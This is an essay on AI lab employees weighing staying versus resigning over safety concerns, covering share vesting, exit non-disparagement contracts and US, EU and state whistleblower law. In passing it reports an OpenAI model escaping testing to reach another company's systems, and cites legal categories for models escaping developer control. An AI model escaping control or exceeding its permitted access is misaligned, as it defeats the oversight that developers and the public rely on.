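Few American officials who resigned in the twentieth century said publicly that they disagreed with the government. For their 1975 book *Resignation in Protest*, Edward Weisband and Thomas Franck counted those who did and examined what happened to their careers. They counted a resignation as a protest if the official made public criticisms that were "reasonably loud, clear, and, above all, attributable" between six months before leaving and two years after. Shapiro (1976) gives their figures in *Book Review*, a mostly critical discussion of the book.

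| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Resigners who protested publicly | 8.7% | 53.8% |
| Protesters who later regained an equal or higher post | 3% | 45.2% |
| Quiet resigners who later regained an equal or higher post | 20% | 41.7% |

American officials who left quietly were nearly seven times as likely to regain their old rank as those who left in protest, and three times as likely to return to government in any capacity (35.8 percent against 11.8 percent). In Britain, protesters did slightly better than quiet resigners. Weisband and Franck thought Americans kept quiet because their political culture punished anyone who broke with the team. British ministers keep their seats in Parliament when they resign, which gives them a political base and somewhere to speak.

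Shapiro considers the comparison between the two countries virtually meaningless because resigning plays a different part in each system. A British opposition party has few other ways to challenge the government or learn what is happening inside it, so a dissenting minister is very valuable to it. In the United States, Congress has its own powers to investigate. Shapiro also points out that the counts don't show why anyone failed to return. Some protesters may have been unwelcome, too disillusioned to want another post, or members of a party that had lost power.

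The American numbers are probably small as well. For example, 3 and 11.8 percent would fit one and four people out of 34. The result could have changed considerably if a few people's careers had gone differently, though hardly enough to close the gap with Britain.

Protest has since become more common in American government. *Should We Stay or Should We Go* (Clark, 2021) describes how more than a hundred federal officials resigned on principle during Donald Trump's first term, many of them together with others. Common Dreams reports that a watchdog group documented dozens more public protests in Trump's second term and called the number "without known precedent". These counts aren't directly comparable with the older ones because they don't include officials who left quietly. But they suggest that the habit of silence can change quickly.

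The British figures suggest that people protest more when they have somewhere to go afterwards. AI researchers can often join a rival lab or a research institute, or start their own company. Nobody appears to have compared how lab staff fared after resigning publicly with how others fared after leaving quietly, so it is unknown whether the field treats protesters more as Britain does or as the United States does.

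### The case for staying

An employee who stays at the lab can see which tests are unfinished and which objections the executives have already heard. Someone who resigns normally loses access to internal results right away. But knowing about a problem doesn't give an employee the power to fix it.

It is harder to establish whether staying gives a person influence. Clark reviews the debate among American commentators after Trump won the 2016 election about whether decent people should work for the new government. Some called career officials the last line of defence against illegal or reckless orders. One rejected staying out of government to preserve one's integrity because it would not make the world safer. The legal scholar David Luban uses the term "desk mitigator" for an official who uses a post to soften terrible policies. He says officials can do this only where the workplace leaves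 some room for resistance.

Jobs at an AI lab differ a lot in how much room they give employees to resist from inside. A tester whose signature the company needs before a launch has much more room than a researcher who can only write another memo, even if the memo gets a friendly reply.

People can easily overestimate their influence from inside, since those who want to keep a job have an obvious reason to believe they do some good in it. Eliot Cohen, a former State Department official, at first encouraged conservatives to serve under Trump as long as they kept a signed, undated resignation letter in the desk. Five days later, after dealing with the incoming team, he withdrew the advice and warned that appointees would probably end up defending the indefensible. Hirschman's point about people underestimating voice suggests the opposite mistake, that employees who leave may give up on their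 influence too soon. Both mistakes probably happen. None of the studies of voice and turnover compared employees' estimates of their influence with what they had actually changed.

The fear of a less careful replacement is also plausible, but the benefit of staying depends on how much less careful the replacement would be. Suppose that Halden, the invented lab, rushes ten safety tests a year. A careful tester catches six of them, and the replacement would catch four. By staying, the tester prevents two more bad tests a year than the replacement would. If the replacement were just as careful, staying would prevent no more. The benefit is larger if Halden would leave the post empty, or if the tester's departure would persuade other careful people to go.

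The best-known example of someone who stayed comes from the Watergate scandal. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered the dismissal of Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor who was investigating him. The attorney general, Elliot Richardson, and his deputy, William Ruckelshaus, resigned rather than do it. Robert Bork, the next in line, also opposed the dismissal but carried it out and stayed. He later told Congress that the White House had already decided to dismiss Cox, and that another resignation would only have crippled the Justice Department. He also said Richardson and Ruckelshaus had both thought he should stay if he dismissed Cox.

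Shapiro credits Bork with keeping the investigation going and appointing a new prosecutor, Leon Jaworski. He also says the two resignations helped force Nixon to hand over the White House tapes and led to the impeachment inquiry. If that is right, leaving and staying each achieved something the other could not. Jacob Coxon and the Anthropic colleagues who publicly agreed with him divided the roles similarly, though they have achieved much less so far.

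Employees can also threaten to leave. Clark argues that acting together is most powerful when senior officials threaten resignation to deter an abuse. OpenAI's staff also threatened to resign together in 2023, but a researcher with a safety concern can't count on that much support.

### The case for leaving first

People who have left can speak more freely, within the limits of their contracts. No manager can take them off a project, and they no longer have to consider how their words will affect the next meeting with colleagues. This argument has some support, since most of the people who have criticised their own lab by name had left or were leaving. But people who leave may still not give a full account. When Anthony Eden resigned as British foreign secretary in 1938, he condemned the prime minister's policy but kept quiet about the incident that had prompted him to go, the rejection of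 President Roosevelt's secret diplomatic approach.

A leaver's knowledge also goes out of date quickly in this industry. Anybody who left OpenAI before it began training its new model in August 2026 has no first-hand knowledge of how that model behaves. Weisband and Franck counted protests made up to two years after a resignation, but a two-year-old description of a lab's safety tests would be nearly useless as a guide to its current ones. A general warning, such as Coxon's complaint that the labs are racing, lasts longer because it stays relevant for as long as they race.

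Complicity is a moral argument, so surveys can't settle it. Clark found that many officials who resigned under Trump wrote in moral language and wanted to avoid taking part in policies they found repugnant, or to distance themselves from them. The argument is strong for someone who builds the thing they object to. It is weaker for someone whose job is to make it safer, although such people may still lend the company respectability. In 2016, one commentator argued that working for the government in any political post would help to legitimise it, while another saw nothing wrong with civil service jobs unconnected to the abuses. At a lab, the second view might excuse a payroll clerk but not a pretraining researcher.

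A visible sacrifice may make a warning more believable, because people who don't mean what they say are less likely to make that sacrifice. Suppose 100 people are willing to warn the public about Halden. Fifty are sincere, and 50 mostly want attention. If they can speak without losing anything, all 100 do, and half the warnings are sincere. If they have to give up their jobs to speak, perhaps only ten of the sincere people and two of the attention-seekers do so. The share of warnings that are sincere rises from 50 to 83 percent, but the public hears 40 fewer sincere warnings.

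These numbers are invented, and the effect on real audiences is unproven. Weisband and Franck recorded what happened to protesters' careers, not whether anyone believed them. The sacrifice may also be smaller than it looks if the person has a better job waiting. A person can also be sincere enough to give up a fortune and still be wrong about the risk.

People who leave may also have other motives. Shapiro writes that anyone who resigns publicly wants to justify the decision as well as explain it, and may therefore be selective with the facts. Few people knew, for instance, that Richardson had spent the week before his resignation helping the White House try to limit Cox's access to the tapes. Weisband and Franck praised Harold Ickes, who left President Truman's cabinet on moral grounds, as too old to have had a selfish purpose, but Truman, hardly a neutral source, said Ickes "wanted to be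 President in the worst way".

An employee's mixed motives don't make a specific allegation false, and a reporter can still check it, though this is harder when the evidence is secret. Shapiro argues that a president sometimes can't answer a protester without revealing sensitive information, and attacks the protester instead. A lab could face the same difficulty over confidential research. Motives matter more for a general warning, because listeners have to rely on the speaker's judgement. Knowing what the speaker stood to gain or lose by leaving is one of the few ways to assess that judgement.

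## What do shares and exit contracts do to the choice?

AI labs pay their staff partly in shares, and employees who leave lose any that have not yet vested. They can therefore lose money by resigning as well as by annoying the boss, so shares alone can't explain why people would leave first and speak afterwards. Some labs have also had departing staff sign contracts that forbid criticism, so these people risk a penalty for speaking even after they leave.

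### From promised shares to money

A lab typically promises a new employee a block of shares that vests, or becomes the employee's to keep, in stages over several years. Someone who leaves early keeps the vested shares and loses the rest. Jacob Coxon told Axios that nothing vests at Anthropic until an employee has been there six months. Companies also tend to grant more shares over time, so long-serving staff usually still have unvested shares they would lose by leaving.

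About 5,300 Anthropic employees had combined holdings of $232 billion after the company listed on the stock market in November 2026, according to Compton (2026) in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*. The average was nearly $44 million, although early employees must hold far more than recent ones. Anthropic's valuation had risen from about $4 billion to $965 billion in three years, according to 董 in *Anthropic考虑IPO后要求所有员工按固定计划卖股，打破行业惯例*, a Chinese-language summary of reporting by The Information.

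Shares in an unlisted company are hard to turn into cash. *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* reports that some Anthropic staff sold a portion of theirs privately to investors before the listing. A lab can also let staff sell a limited number of shares to investors at a set price. After a listing, staff can sell on the stock market, but usually only after a lock-up, a period when insiders agree not to sell. A listing doesn't cancel vesting. *Shares Eligible for Future Sale*, the law firm Cooley's model wording for a prospectus, keeps vesting restrictions in force alongside the lock-up.

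### A researcher with $4 million

Suppose Halden, the invented lab, gives a researcher $4 million in shares that vest evenly over four years, with the first portion vesting after six months. For simplicity, the share price stays constant. The last column applies only if Halden has an exit contract that lets it cancel the vested shares of people who criticise it.

| Time at Halden | Vested | Lost by leaving | Also at risk under the exit contract |
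|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | $0 | $4 million | $0 |
| 1 year | $1 million | $3 million | $1 million |
| 2 years | $2 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| 4 years | $4 million | $0 | $4 million |

After two years, the researcher learns something alarming. Suppose a complaint to a manager carries a 5 percent chance of dismissal, and public criticism under the researcher's own name 50 percent. With $2 million unvested, the expected cost is $100,000 for the complaint and $1 million for the public criticism. Resigning forfeits the full $2 million. Financially, complaining internally is by far the cheapest way to speak, and resigning in order to speak is the most expensive.

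The order changes if the researcher has already decided to leave. The researcher then loses the $2 million either way, and can avoid any further risk by waiting until after the last day at work to speak. After four years, the researcher can leave and speak without losing any shares. Vesting therefore gives researchers a reason to delay leaving and, once they have decided to leave, to wait until they have gone before speaking.

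This kind of exit contract takes away the advantage of waiting. The longer the researcher has worked at Halden, the more money a single critical remark could cost them after they leave. Cash is safer than shares because Halden can't cancel it. If the researcher had sold $1 million of the vested shares at the two-year point, Halden could cancel only the other $1 million.

But when a company runs the share sale, it can decide who takes part. It could let a critic keep their shares but not invite them to sell, leaving a former employee with wealth on paper that they couldn't spend. Halden would lose that power once its shares were publicly listed and the lock-up had ended.

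### What OpenAI asked leavers to sign

Until May 2024, OpenAI gave departing staff an agreement that forbade them to criticise the company for life. Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed it that month. Even acknowledging the agreement's existence would breach it, according to Piper's report, which is quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested shares, according to a passage reproduced by Willison. Piper thought a typical holding was probably worth millions of dollars.

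The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* notes that OpenAI's ban covered even criticism based entirely on public facts. Companies often pay departing staff extra for such a promise, but OpenAI offered its staff only the shares they had already earned. The termination letter gave them 60 days to sign.

Because the agreements were secret, outsiders could not tell whether former employees were silent because they were content or because they were barred from speaking. Current employees thinking of leaving could not easily learn what terms they would face. A post on the forum LessWrong, relayed by AIWI, estimated that the agreements had bound more than 500 people.

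Daniel Kokotajlo, who had lost confidence in OpenAI, refused to sign the exit contract. AIWI values the shares he was risking at about $2 million, or 85 percent of his family's net worth. He still could not tell everything he knew because, according to *OpenAI Exodus*, he remained under an ordinary non-disclosure agreement, which protects confidential information. This may be one reason his first public criticism was so general.

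*Articles about recent OpenAI departures* reports that Cullen O'Keefe, who also left, said he had no non-disparagement obligations to OpenAI. It suggests that the same may have been true of Jan Leike, given how openly he had just criticised the company. William Saunders, however, gave no explanation when he left in February 2024, and replied "no comment" when asked for one.

OpenAI reversed its position within days of the Vox story. Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that the provision should never have been in its documents. Getahun's *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements* reports that he also said he had not known about it. Vox then obtained company documents that made his denial harder to believe. Altman had signed papers that set up the company holding the staff's shares and gave OpenAI wide powers to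 take shares back or stop former employees from selling them. Jason Kwon, another senior executive, had signed a termination letter that stated the 60-day condition in plain language, where even a hasty reader could have seen it.

Altman may well be right that OpenAI never cancelled anyone's shares. If nearly everyone signs and then keeps quiet, a company has no reason to carry out the threat. The Institute for Law & AI argues that even contracts a court might throw out deter people, because a worried employee can't be sure how a judge would rule.

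Later in May, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares, whether or not they had signed, and would not enforce the ban on criticism, so Kokotajlo presumably kept his $2 million. He did not know this when he took the risk, and accounts that say he gave up the shares describe what he expected at the time.

It is less clear whether everyone got the letter. *OpenAI Fallout* warns that OpenAI had not promised to release "all" former staff, and that anyone still bound would be unable to say so. The promise also covered only one-way agreements, in which only the employee agrees not to criticise. AIWI counts just five people who have publicly confirmed their release. But most people have no reason to announce a letter from a former employer, so this count is a poor guide to how many OpenAI released, and Piper was quite confident that the release was broad.

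### The complaint to the financial regulator

In July 2024 it emerged that lawyers for a group of OpenAI insiders had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, that the company's agreements broke SEC Rule 21F-17. The rule forbids impeding anyone from contacting SEC staff about a possible breach of securities law, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. According to the complaint, OpenAI's agreements made no exception for such contact. They also appeared to require staff to ask the company's permission before going to a regulator, as Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* recounts. OpenAI replied that it had never tried to prevent disclosures to regulators.

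Because the rule covers threats, it would be no defence that OpenAI never enforced its agreements. But it protects only reports to the SEC, and only about securities law. It would help an employee who thought OpenAI had misled investors about a safety test. It would do nothing for one who wanted to tell a newspaper that the company was moving too fast. (Other laws protect some further disclosures.)

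### What other labs ask for

Anthropic had also used non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements. Sam McCandlish, one of its co-founders, acknowledged this on LessWrong in the summer of 2024 and wrote that the company was removing the clauses and would not enforce old ones against people who raised safety concerns. A co-founder's public commitment has some value, but it is weaker than a signed release. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI don't seem to have published their current exit agreements.

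Meta has shown that it will enforce a contract against a former employee. When Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook policy director, wrote a critical memoir, *Careless People*, Meta used an arbitration clause in her contract to bar her from promoting it. Transformer describes her on stage in London, making a show of sealing her lips whenever Facebook came up. Her case had little to do with advanced AI, but staff in Meta's AI division presumably infer that the company might do the same to them.

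Contracts can also make it harder to leave. *Loosening the Confidentiality Straitjacket* (2026), a law review note, argues that confidentiality agreements can restrict movement between jobs as much as a ban on joining a competitor. A researcher whose expertise consists largely of things their last employer calls confidential may find it hard to know what they can use in a new job.

### Anthropic's stock market listing

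Anthropic's listing let staff sell only a small part of their shares at first. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) reports that directors and officers other than the founders, along with current and former employees and consultants, could sell up to 10 percent of the group's locked-up holdings from the first day of trading. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) puts this at up to 315 million shares, worth about $26 billion at the $83 offer price.

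Further releases follow, covering shares held by others as well as by staff:

| Date | Shares that may come out of lock-up |
|---|---|
| 15 December 2026 | 303 million |
| 5 January 2027 | 303 million |
| 19 January 2027 | 353 million |
| 2 February 2027 | 353 million |
| Shortly after the 2026 results | 1.7 billion |

More shares become available to sell after later earnings reports, until holders can sell everything. Former employees are in the same group as current ones, so the lock-up would still have applied to someone who resigned in protest during the week of the listing. The value of their shares can swing widely during the lock-up. Anthropic's stock opened at $111.50 and closed that Friday at $88.30, so a holding worth $2 million at the opening was worth about $1.6 million by then.

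Anthropic also considered making all its staff sell through preset plans, which fix the timing, price and number of shares in advance. According to 董, the company wanted to avoid accusations of insider trading while still letting information flow freely among employees. It had not decided by late July. Companies normally use such plans only for executives, and ordinary staff would no longer be able to choose when to sell. Without the plans, the company might tell staff less, which would prevent them from raising concerns about test results they hadn't seen.

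The reported terms restrict when staff may sell their shares but do not restrict what they may say about safety. US law limits how a company may promote its shares while it prepares a listing, and Anthropic worded its brief June announcement to comply. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks still published their warnings in September, during these preparations. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also provides for a special class of shares that gives staff other than the co-founders votes on certain limited matters but has no financial value.

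Coxon left Anthropic two months before his first shares would have vested, so he had none to sell when the company listed. The value of what he gave up is not public. He still held shares in OpenAI, which made the loss easier to bear. Those shares also meant that publicly accusing OpenAI of irresponsibility was, if anything, against his financial interest.

### Do secrecy contracts really silence people?

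The best evidence on whether nondisclosure agreements keep people quiet comes from changes in state law. Sockin, Sojourner and Starr (2026), in *Nondisclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, studied what happened when California, New Jersey and Illinois stopped firms from using these agreements to hide unlawful conduct at work. They used millions of reviews on Glassdoor, where current and former employees rate their employers. If the agreements had been keeping people quiet, reviews should have become more negative after the laws passed, especially in industries where the agreements are common.

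They did. Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026), a summary of the research, gives these results:

- the average employer rating fell by about 6 percent, mostly because of firms that already had low ratings;
- mentions of harassment rose by 24 percent;
- reviewers wrote about 8 percent more under "Cons" and no more under "Pros";
- advice to management rose by 6 percent;
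- reviewers became less likely to hide details of who they were.

If the laws caused the whole increase in mentions of harassment, then before the laws people were withholding about a fifth of the mentions they would otherwise have made. An earlier version of the paper, *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (2022), also found an increase in work-related complaints to federal agencies, so the effect was not limited to anonymous reviews.

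However, the laws also strengthened protection against retaliation, as Sockin and colleagues acknowledge. Some people may have spoken because they felt safer from punishment rather than because a contract no longer bound them. The effect was larger in industries that rely on secrecy contracts, which suggests that the contracts mattered, but it is hard to say how much of the total effect they account for.

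Similar laws also seem to have changed what reached the press. Holstead, Huang and Pinto (2025), in *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News*, found that affected firms received more news coverage than comparable firms, particularly about legal issues and social responsibility. The articles were more negative and moved share prices more. The increase was concentrated in firms with large workforces and a high media profile. AI labs have a high media profile, but most have far fewer staff than a typical large company.

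*Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent* (deHaan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an early draft, reports that workplace safety and other conditions improved after states limited these agreements. Employers may have behaved better because they expected bad behaviour to become public.

These studies make it very likely that secrecy contracts keep some people quiet. But the studies cover harassment, workplace safety and other ordinary misconduct, and the laws in the Glassdoor study freed people to discuss only unlawful conduct. Those laws would have done little for a researcher who objected to a lab's lawful strategy.

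### Can money explain why people leave first?

Money explains some of the delay. Transformer points out that OpenAI staff can be fired without cause and lose a lucrative future payout, which is a good reason to keep quiet while their shares are vesting. Axios notes that earlier researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, had worked there for years and presumably left with vested shares. An employee who waited for shares to vest before leaving and speaking out would fit the popular image of the lab employee who waits to raise concerns.

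Kokotajlo and Coxon don't fit that pattern. Kokotajlo risked most of his family's wealth, and Coxon left just before his first shares arrived. But they are famous partly because of those sacrifices. People who put the money first and keep quiet don't appear in the newspapers, so we can't judge from two exceptions how many people do this.

Exit contracts are a worse explanation for the pattern, because they also silence people who have left. After three years, the Halden researcher has $3 million vested and $1 million unvested. Criticising the lab publicly while employed puts the unvested $1 million at risk. If the researcher leaves, signs OpenAI's old terms and then criticises the lab, the $1 million is already lost and the vested $3 million is at risk too. A lab with such a contract should therefore see anonymous leaks, a few people who refuse to sign, and many who never speak publicly,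 rather than a stream of outspoken former employees.

Events at OpenAI fit this fairly well. The letter from 13 current and former lab employees came out in June 2024, within weeks of the company's reversal, and six former employees signed it by name. Saunders, who had offered no comment in February, criticised Altman in TIME in June. Other events between February and June, including Leike's resignation and the Vox story, may also have played a part, so the timing doesn't prove that the contract had kept anyone from speaking.

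Large holdings don't stop people from speaking when the risk of punishment is low. In July 2026, with the listing months away, hundreds of people from Anthropic signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier", along with their chief executive. Many must have had millions at stake, but hardly any can have expected to lose that money by signing.

Anthropic's listing may soon provide a better test of whether shares have been keeping worried employees there quiet. On the day trading began, Palazzolo asked in *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* whether newly rich staff would leave. If shares have been keeping them quiet, resignations and sharper public criticism should become more common as the lock-ups end during 2027. If many employees leave without criticizing the company, that would suggest they had been waiting for the money but not holding back criticism.

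## Which warnings does the law protect?

American whistleblower laws mostly protect employees who report that their company has broken the law. They do much less for a lab employee who warns that a lawful plan is dangerous. Since January 2026, California has protected some lab staff who report such dangers, but only if their job involves dealing with serious risks and they tell the right people. None of the American laws or bills described here protects an employee who goes to a journalist.

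### One lawful launch, three people to tell

Suppose Halden, the invented lab, is in San Francisco, earns more than $500 million a year and has not listed its shares. In this version, Halden finishes every test its safety policy requires before launching H3 and reports the results honestly. But a researcher finds that a few carefully worded requests get H3 to give expert help with a biological weapon, and believes this could kill thousands of people. Halden thinks its filters are good enough, and no American law forbids the launch. The researcher tells a manager, a regulator or a journalist, and Halden fires the researcher for it.

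The table shows whether each law would protect the researcher. For the laws of other places, it assumes that the researcher works there.

| Law | Told a manager | Told a regulator | Told a journalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's general law, section 1102.5 | No | No | No |
| California's SB 53, staff who handle serious risks | Yes | Yes, if it is the attorney general or a federal authority | No |
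| California's SB 53, other staff | No | No | No |
| US securities law | Only at a listed company, and only about fraud or similar breaches | Only about breaches of securities law or fraud | No |
| EU whistleblower directive | If the launch breaches the AI Act or defeats its purpose | Same | Same, and only as a last resort or in an emergency |
| General laws of New York and Illinois | Yes | Yes | No |
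| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill, not yet law) | Probably | Yes, if Halden failed to respond properly | No |

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects employees in every industry who report information to a government agency, a manager, or a colleague with the authority to investigate (Justia, *CA Labor Code § 1102.5*, 2024). The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals a breach of a law or regulation. An employee who is reasonably mistaken about the breach is still protected, but the researcher at Halden is not, because they know that the launch is legal.

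The answer changes if Halden launches H3 with the biological-weapons test half done, as in the earlier version of the story. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. If Halden's framework promises to finish the test before launch, Halden has broken state law, and section 1102.5 protects any California employee who reports this to a manager or an agency. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* also lists misleading statements about the framework and unreported safety incidents among the breaches that all employees can now report. SB 53 therefore probably protects most staff more by making these breaches illegal than through its own whistleblower section.

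### What SB 53 says about lawful dangers

SB 53's whistleblower section covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). These incidents include deaths after a lab loses control of a model, and thefts of a model that cause injury or financial loss. An employee who tests models for biological risks is clearly covered. The Institute for Law & AI thinks a court could read the definition broadly enough to include everyone who works on information security, or so narrowly that it includes only a few members of the safety team. A researcher who trains new models, as Jacob Coxon did at Anthropic, is probably not covered.

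SB 53 doesn't cover contractors either, although labs often use them to test models for dangerous abilities. An earlier draft included them, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who was eligible.

The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the lab's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety. The danger has to come from a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, because a model does one of these things:

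- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escapes the control of its developer or user.

The researcher's fear about H3 fits the first item. A fear that criminals would direct H3 to attack hospital computers would not fit any of them, however many patients might die, because a human would be in charge. The predicted harm must also be large enough. In one of the summer's escapes from testing, an OpenAI model reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, ask whether the law would have protected an employee who had warned the government beforehand. An employee who predicted only that break-in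 would have had trouble under SB 53, because the damage seems to have been far below the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion.

Luskin (2025) argues in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that the law requires more than a good-faith belief from whistleblowers. The Institute for Law & AI considers "reasonable cause to believe" a friendly standard and notes that California already used it. The Institute is right about the standard of belief, since employees don't have to prove that a catastrophe is coming. But Luskin has a point about what they must believe. An employee would find it hard to estimate whether a new kind of failure would injure 40 people or 60, and could lose protection by guessing wrong.

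SB 53 protects a report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee who has the authority to investigate. Luskin notes that it is unclear whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority. If a researcher's job is to test for biological risks, SB 53 protects her when she reports a concern to her manager or the attorney general, but not when she calls a journalist.

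Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also have a reasonable internal process that lets covered employees anonymously report catastrophic dangers and breaches of SB 53's transparency rules. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, leaving out any whom the report accuses.

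An employee needs only good faith to use this process, but needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. The Institute for Law & AI points out that someone could use the process properly, lose their anonymity and have no claim if the company retaliates. The law also doesn't explicitly stop a company from trying to work out who sent a report.

An employee who sues is in a fairly good position. Once they show that the report contributed to the punishment, the lab must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same thing anyway. A judge can also order temporary relief while the case continues. The state's own penalty is only $10,000 per violation, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue brings in every 11 minutes or less, so deterrence depends mostly on the threat of damages in a lawsuit.

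What happens to the report is less certain. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if nobody has broken the law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks. SB 53 lowers the chance of punishment but may hardly raise the chance of change, so it offers little to employees who stay silent because they think reporting is futile.

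### What changes when a lab sells shares to the public?

Two federal laws protect people who report financial wrongdoing. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects staff of listed companies who report suspected fraud or breaches of Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules, whether they tell a manager, a federal agency or Congress. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 isn't limited to listed companies and offers more, including double back pay and the right to sue directly in federal court, but it protects only people who have reported to the SEC.

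The Supreme Court settled that last point in 2018, in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers*. Paul Somers, a vice-president at a company that owned data centres, had complained to senior managers about suspected breaches of securities law, and the company dismissed him. The court ruled unanimously that Dodd-Frank did not protect him because he had not contacted the SEC. The ruling gives employees a reason to go to the regulator before their manager, or at the same time, which is a drawback for companies that want to hear about problems first.

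If an employee of Halden tells only a manager that the company is deceiving its investors, neither federal law protects the employee before the company lists on a stock market, though section 1102.5 would cover the report in California. Sarbanes-Oxley covers it after the listing. US staff at Meta, which is listed, and at Google DeepMind, whose parent Alphabet is listed, already had this protection. Anthropic's US staff gained it when the company listed.

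Courts and officials at first read Sarbanes-Oxley narrowly. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010, and the Supreme Court extended it to contractors' staff in 2014. SB 53 uses a vague phrase to define which employees it covers, and courts and officials could read that narrowly too.

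Both federal laws protect the researcher at Halden for reporting H3's dangers only if the researcher believes that Halden misled investors, for example by telling them that H3 could not help anyone build a weapon. Employees have less to report if their lab warns investors frankly about catastrophe. Anthropic's chief executive and several of its researchers have described such dangers in public, so an employee there who merely agrees with them has no securities complaint.

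Dodd-Frank also pays some whistleblowers a share of the fines, but SB 53 does not. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) reports that the SEC has awarded more than $2.2 billion to over 444 whistleblowers since 2012.

### Protection in Europe

The European Union's whistleblower directive of 2019 has applied to breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, since 2 August 2026. The EU's AI Office, which supervises the makers of general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025, about eight months before that protection began. The tool accepts anonymous reports and lets officials ask the sender follow-up questions.

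The directive's definition of a breach includes conduct that defeats the purpose of a law without strictly violating it. The AI Act requires makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. H3's launch could therefore be a breach in Europe even though it is legal in California. A researcher employed in the EU could report it to a manager or go straight to the authorities.

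The directive can also protect an employee who tells a journalist. Normally, the employee must first have reported to the authorities, and the authorities must have failed to take adequate action in time, usually within three months. The employee can go straight to a journalist if they reasonably believe the public faces an imminent or obvious danger, which might well include a model that helps people make biological weapons. The directive also covers contractors, job applicants and former staff.

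National laws put the directive into effect and govern jobs in the EU. A researcher in San Francisco could send a report through the AI Office's tool, but European law could probably do little about a dismissal in California.

British law resembles the EU's in some ways. It protects workers who report a likely danger to anyone's health or safety, even if nobody is breaking the law, and it protects disclosures to the press under strict conditions. This matters for Google DeepMind, which is headquartered in London.

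### Is New York a better place to work than California?

New York's general whistleblower law probably protects people who warn about a danger that breaks no law. It covers contractors as well as employees and, according to the Institute for Law & AI, applies to reports of a significant danger to even a single person. An employee must usually try to tell a supervisor before going to a public agency, though there are exceptions for emergencies. The state's RAISE Act, which regulates large AI developers from January 2027, appears to add no protections for staff.

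Illinois protects any employee who believes in good faith that the employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. Sayidali and colleagues write that states mostly protect only reports of lawbreaking and name New York as the only exception, but Illinois seems to be another. The New York and Illinois laws don't help most lab researchers, who work in California.

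### After the last day at work

A former employee has no job to lose, but can still face a lawsuit over confidential information or have trouble finding work. Section 1102.5 helps with finding work, because it forbids a new employer to punish someone for reporting a breach of law at a previous job. This protection could be valuable in a field with few employers.

SB 53 in effect defines a covered employee in the present tense, as someone who "is" responsible for certain risks, and doesn't mention former staff. A tester who resigns and then writes to the attorney general may therefore have weaker protection than one who writes before resigning. The law also bars labs from enforcing contracts that stop covered employees from making protected reports, but it is unclear whether this helps someone who has already left. New York's law and the EU directive both explicitly include former workers.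 Lab staff in California have a legal reason to report before they leave, even if their shares make it financially safer to wait.

Trade secrets create a further risk for current and former staff. Since 2016, federal law has protected people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only if they do so to report a suspected violation of law. The researcher who accepts that the launch is legal but sends the attorney general details of how H3 works doesn't clearly qualify.

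### The bill in Congress

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S.1792) would fill several of these gaps. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties. Bill Sponsor's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) lists no action since the Senate referred it to a committee that day. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Sayidali and colleagues called the Act's best chance of reaching a vote. A broader draft law, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), includes a section against retaliation. Congress had passed none of these by late August 2026.

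The U.S. Senate bill *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would cover current and former employees and contractors anywhere in the country, whatever their job. It would protect them when they report breaches of federal law, security flaws that might let someone steal advanced AI, or "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to regulators, law enforcement, Congress, a supervisor or a colleague with the power to act. They could not sign away these rights in a contract.

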